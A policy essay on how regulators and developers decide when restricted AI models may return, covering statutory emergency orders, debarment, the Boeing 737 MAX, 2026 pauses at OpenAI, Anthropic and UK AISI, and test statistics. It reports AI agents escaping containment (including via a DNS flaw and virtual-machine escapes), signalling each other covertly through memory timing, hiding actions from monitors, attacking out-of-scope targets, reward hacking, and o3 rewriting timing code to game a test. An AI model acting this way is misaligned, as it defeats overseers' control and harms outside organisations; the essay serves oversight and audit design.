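A developer that has fixed its problems will want the restriction lifted, whether that is a suspension, a ban on federal contracts or a cut in computing power. Somebody then has to decide, on imperfect evidence, whether the developer is safe enough. The developer has reason to push for a return too soon, because it loses money every day it waits. The official who imposed the restriction may fear being blamed if the model later causes harm, and so has reason to keep it in place too long.

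### A date or a proof

A restriction can end on a fixed date or when someone shows that the danger has gone. A fixed date protects the developer from an official who never lifts the order, but it can let a dangerous model return before anyone has fixed it. Requiring proof protects the public better, though an official can prolong the restriction by repeatedly asking for more tests.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a repaired model is still dangerous. The model returns to the market if the government has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. Suppose also that another month's suspension would cost $300 million, and that a dangerous model would do $5 billion of harm in that month. The expected harm from release is then $1 billion, so it is better to wait until the chance of danger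 falls below 6%. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of waiting.

The official can also lift the restriction in stages, for example by allowing internal use on isolated machines before a public release. This limits the harm from a mistake and gives the official more evidence, but customers wait longer for the full product.

### How an emergency order would end

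Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to state in any emergency order the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to lift all or part of the order once the developer met those conditions, or once the model would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk without the order.

The developer could apply for this at any time, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide and give written reasons. After a refusal, the Secretary could summarily reject another application unless it relied substantially on new facts or on facts not reasonably available before.

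If nobody acts, a provisional order expires after at most 45 days and a final order after at most 90. In the earlier example, the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 June, and the final order ran out on 14 October. The Secretary could renew the final order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Evidence from June would not be enough if the developer had fixed the problem in August.

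The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. An unrepaired model could therefore return if the department forgot to renew the order by 14 October. Congress could prevent this by letting the Secretary renew an order up to a week late.

The conditions also need careful drafting. Suppose the order requires the developer to block one method of bypassing its safeguards, and after it does, testers find another that works just as well. The Secretary would have to lift the order and issue a new one. A broader condition, such as "adequate safeguards", would avoid this but leave the developer unsure how to comply. A better condition would name a type of attack, the maximum success rate and who will run the test.

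The Secretary could also write the order so that it eases in stages, because the bill allows restrictions that depend on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, an order could ban internal use except on computers with no internet connection. The developer could then resume some work as soon as it had such computers, without applying to anyone.

The bill does not say who bears the burden of proof when a developer applies to have an order lifted, although it places the burden on the Secretary at a hearing on a provisional order. It sets no consequence if the Secretary misses the 14-day deadline. The Secretary need not publish refusals, so other developers would learn little about what fails to satisfy the department. The bill also doesn't require an independent test before the Secretary lifts an order, so a Secretary under political pressure could accept the developer's word.

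### Coming back from debarment

A federal contractor's debarment usually ends on a fixed date. The contractor does not have to prove that it has improved, although an official must still judge it responsible before awarding it a contract. The agency can extend the debarment if the government still needs protection, but not solely because of the original misconduct. A company that has already reformed can apply to end its debarment early.

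Agencies can also let a company back under an administrative agreement. The company typically promises to reform its ethics and compliance programmes and pays for an independent monitor. The agency can debar the company for breaking the agreement.

The oil company BP returned this way after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers in 2010. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012 and let it back in March 2014 under a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and corporate governance. An independent auditor approved by the EPA had to report each year on whether BP was complying. Within a week of signing, BP bid for new oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

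Part of BP's exclusion had no end date. Under the Clean Water Act, a facility where a company committed certain pollution crimes cannot be used for federal contracts until the EPA certifies that the company has corrected the cause. Congress could apply the same rule to an AI developer with badly protected model weights, because unless the developer fixes its security, the weights will be as easy to steal after three years as on the first day.

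A monitored return would suit a large developer whose models the government needs. Agencies could resume buying while the developer finished long repairs, such as rebuilding a network, and the monitor could check the interim limits every month. But Facebook also paid for outside assessments under an official order, and they missed the Cambridge Analytica affair. To reduce this risk, the agency should choose the monitor, receive the reports directly, and decide in advance which missed repairs would end the agreement.

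### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service shows how thorough a government can be when it requires proof. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, just over 20 months later.

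Boeing had to change the software to compare readings from two sensors and limit how strongly it could act. Before carrying passengers, airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, give pilots new simulator training and test-fly each stored aircraft. FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft, and pilots from several countries tried the new training. The agency published the proposed changes for public comment before finalizing them. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021 to clear the aircraft to fly.

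A fixed date would have worked badly. Boeing repeatedly predicted an earlier return, and in December 2019 the FAA publicly called Boeing's schedule unrealistic. Meanwhile, reviewers found other problems, including a computer fault and wiring that might short-circuit. Under the timetable in section 8, keeping the aircraft grounded for this long would have taken a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. The Secretary could probably have justified each renewal, because no approved repair was ready.

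The FAA's checks made the aircraft safer but did not fix the problems within Boeing. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The settlement required a better compliance programme but no independent monitor. Three years later, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that secure it. The Justice Department then concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing disputed this.

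An AI regulator should distinguish between a model and its developer. If a developer released a dangerous model because managers ignored its testers, the repaired model can go back on sale once it passes a new test. The regulator would still need to watch how the developer makes its next few release decisions.

### OpenAI restarts twice

AI developers paused and restarted several kinds of work in 2026 without an emergency order or a formal audit. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company responded by isolating untrusted code more strictly, tightening network controls, removing shared services that agents might exploit, and giving staff and systems fewer standing permissions.

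OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated classifiers now look for signs of unauthorised behaviour and pass them to other systems for investigation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

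OpenAI let work resume in stages, assessing individual workloads first. It held back its largest reinforcement-learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, then restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It said it had set higher standards for the training environment, but did not specify in its announcement what requirements a run had to meet before restarting.

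OpenAI judged its own repairs, though it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the attack. It also published a full technical report on the attack. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the two groups had not verified this.

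On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model escaped again. OpenAI had replaced live internet access during training with an "offline world" of stored web pages, but the model found a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown also failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the earlier upgrades were insufficient. The upgrades may still have stopped other escapes, but the restart had relied on a flawed barrier.

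OpenAI paused frontier training again and used teams of its most capable hacking models to attack its own defences. The models found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that are supposed to confine them. They also found a way to send each other messages by changing how quickly data loaded from a processor's memory. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

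In a summary of the results quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. According to the fuller account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some weaknesses did let agents "reach the live internet". The monitors would probably have noticed, but that is less reassuring if the automatic shutdown fails again.

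OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the main public account of these repairs, appeared on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed, so outsiders could only criticise the decision afterwards. OpenAI still trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, and that it has not said what those safeguards would be.

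OpenAI has since made its restart procedure more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the reviews can stop a release, but the company has not promised that an outsider will check the evidence.

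### Anthropic and UK AISI resume their tests

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models broke into real organisations. It also briefly stopped its internal tests. On 31 August, it announced that the outside tests had resumed. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the main fix, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

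Outside testers must also meet new conditions. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that they must use isolated computers with no internet access by default, check the system's security beforehand and watch the model throughout. KultureGeek's *Anthropic reprend les tests cyber externes de Claude avec de nouveaux garde-fous* adds that they must make a supervised escape attempt before a large series of tests. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because a persistent model with an impossible task may look for a way round it.

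The company also flagged more than 10% of its training exercises for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task. It paused some higher-risk exercises for several weeks while it added a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Most have resumed, but some were still on hold at the end of August. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

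Anthropic says the new classifier would have caught the earlier incidents, but the company checked this itself. A classifier can easily be tuned to recognise three known cases and still miss a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was planning an independent review with METR. The outside tests therefore restarted before METR had reviewed the incidents.

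UK AISI faced a similar decision about resuming its own highest-risk cyber evaluations, which it had paused after agents acted against real people and organisations. It had publicly committed to three changes before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by 1 October, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations. Anyone could compare the reported changes with AISI's earlier commitments, which was not possible with OpenAI's restarts.

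| Pause | Length | Who judged the repairs | Still restricted at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | OpenAI | Live internet access in training |
| Anthropic, July and August | Several weeks | Anthropic; a METR review was planned | Some higher-risk training exercises |
| UK AISI, August and September | Until about 1 October | UK AISI, with government security experts | Some evaluations |

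In every case, the organisation that made the repairs also decided they were good enough. An outside check of one narrow claim doesn't have to take long. For example, if METR had spent three days trying to reach the internet from OpenAI's training environment, the September pause would have lasted 14 days instead of 11. METR might also have missed the remaining holes, but it would have had no training schedule to protect.

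### How many clean tests are enough?

Officials deciding whether to let a model back will often rely on repeated tests. Suppose a developer claims that its repaired model attempts an unauthorised attack in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks in *n* independent tests would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 tests. An auditor who sees no attacks in 299 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the model attempts an attack in one test, the auditor needs 473 tests in total for the same confidence.

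A small test can be unfair to a good model, as the table shows.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 299 runs | Chance of at most one failure in 473 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A model ten times safer than the limit would fail the shorter test about 25% of the time and the longer one only 8% of the time. If the runs don't cost much, the developer should prefer the longer test.

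The auditor has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the plan is to stop after 299 clean runs but continue to 473 if there is one failure, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. If the developer could take the 299-run test 14 times and report only the best result, the same model would have a better than even chance of passing. The auditor should run the test or see the record of every attempt.

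A dangerous tendency can be much easier to detect than to rule out. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs. The attacks were on software suppliers outside the scope of its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. At that rate, an auditor would expect about 87 failures in 299 runs, and the chance of nine clean runs in a row is below 5%.

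UK AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the result describes the model's tendencies rather than the protected product that customers use. If a developer cited its classifiers as the reason to return a model like this, the auditor would have to test the classifiers separately and ask what happens when they fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown reportedly did in September.

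Astra did much better in OpenAI's own tests. The company set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's tests, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed an out-of-scope attack in only 6.3% of runs. Astra might behave well in the situation OpenAI chose and badly in others, or UK AISI might have tested a different version. Either way, a clean result is weak evidence about situations the test did not include.

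OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of decoy tests. If there were 300, Astra's true rate of such attempts in that situation is probably below 1%. If there were only 20, it could be almost 14%. A developer that publishes a clean result should publish the number of tests with it.

Even a 1% limit may be far too high. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. The runs must also differ in realistic ways, because repeating one task 2,995 times mainly shows how the model handles that task.

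A staged return can reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in testing. Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a day and fails once in every 100,000. A test of 299 runs would miss the failure 99.7% of the time. If the model returned to 1% of its normal work for two weeks, it would handle 1.4 million tasks and fail about 14 times. This works well when a monitor can catch the failures and staff can reverse them, but it would be reckless if the failures might kill people, since the regulator would be using the public to find them.

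### When a model can tell it is being tested

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only until the test ends. METR raised this possibility in 2025 after examining OpenAI's o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one timed test, o3 replaced the timing functions with its own code to make its work look faster. This shows that a model's actions can make a test score wrong, though it doesn't show that o3 would hide a dangerous tendency.

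Suppose a model recognises four out of five tests and never misbehaves in those. After 299 clean runs, an auditor would conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. But only a fifth of the runs could have revealed a failure, so the rate in ordinary use could be almost 5%. The auditor would need 1,497 clean runs to conclude that it is below 1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough.

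The auditor seldom knows what share of tests a model recognises, but can lower that share by basing tests on real tasks and removing obvious clues, such as invented company names or targets that are suspiciously easy to attack. The auditor can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Finding none is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing, because a model does not always write down what influences its behaviour.

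Records of ordinary use provide better evidence. If a developer has kept monitoring logs from before the restriction, the auditor can compare the model's behaviour in those logs with its behaviour in tests. A large difference would be a good reason to refuse a full return. For a new model not yet used outside tests, the auditor has to give more weight to whether the safeguards would contain it if it misbehaved. OpenAI tested its defences this way in September by having other agents attack them.

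### Auditing a retrained model

How much of the audit a developer needs to repeat depends on the repair. If the developer adds a new filter around a model and leaves the weights alone, most earlier findings about the model still hold, so the auditor can concentrate on whether the filter works and how often it blocks harmless requests.

Retraining changes a model's weights, which can alter behaviour unrelated to the original fault. Suppose a developer trains its model to stop attacking systems outside its task. The model might also become less willing to report security flaws to its users, or it might learn to carry out the same attacks in ways the monitor does not detect. An auditor who repeated only the failed test would miss both problems.

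The second problem is especially likely if the developer uses the monitor's verdicts in training. A model can earn the reward by behaving well or by fooling the monitor, and the developer can't tell which from the verdicts. This is why Anthropic had to add a system to avoid rewarding evasion. The auditor should therefore use different monitors from those used in the retraining.

Later training can also undo a repair. Developers often continue reinforcement learning to improve a model, and this may bring back a behavior that the safety training had only suppressed. Section 8 would not prevent this, because it covers modified models only until the Secretary lifts the order.

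A full audit of every update would be impractical because developers change their models often. The developer could run a fixed set of tests on each new version and send the results to the auditor, who would do a full audit after any major retraining. Whoever approves the model's return should name the version that passed and state how much further training the developer can do before the model needs another audit. Until the model is allowed back, customers could use an older version if it does not have the same fault.
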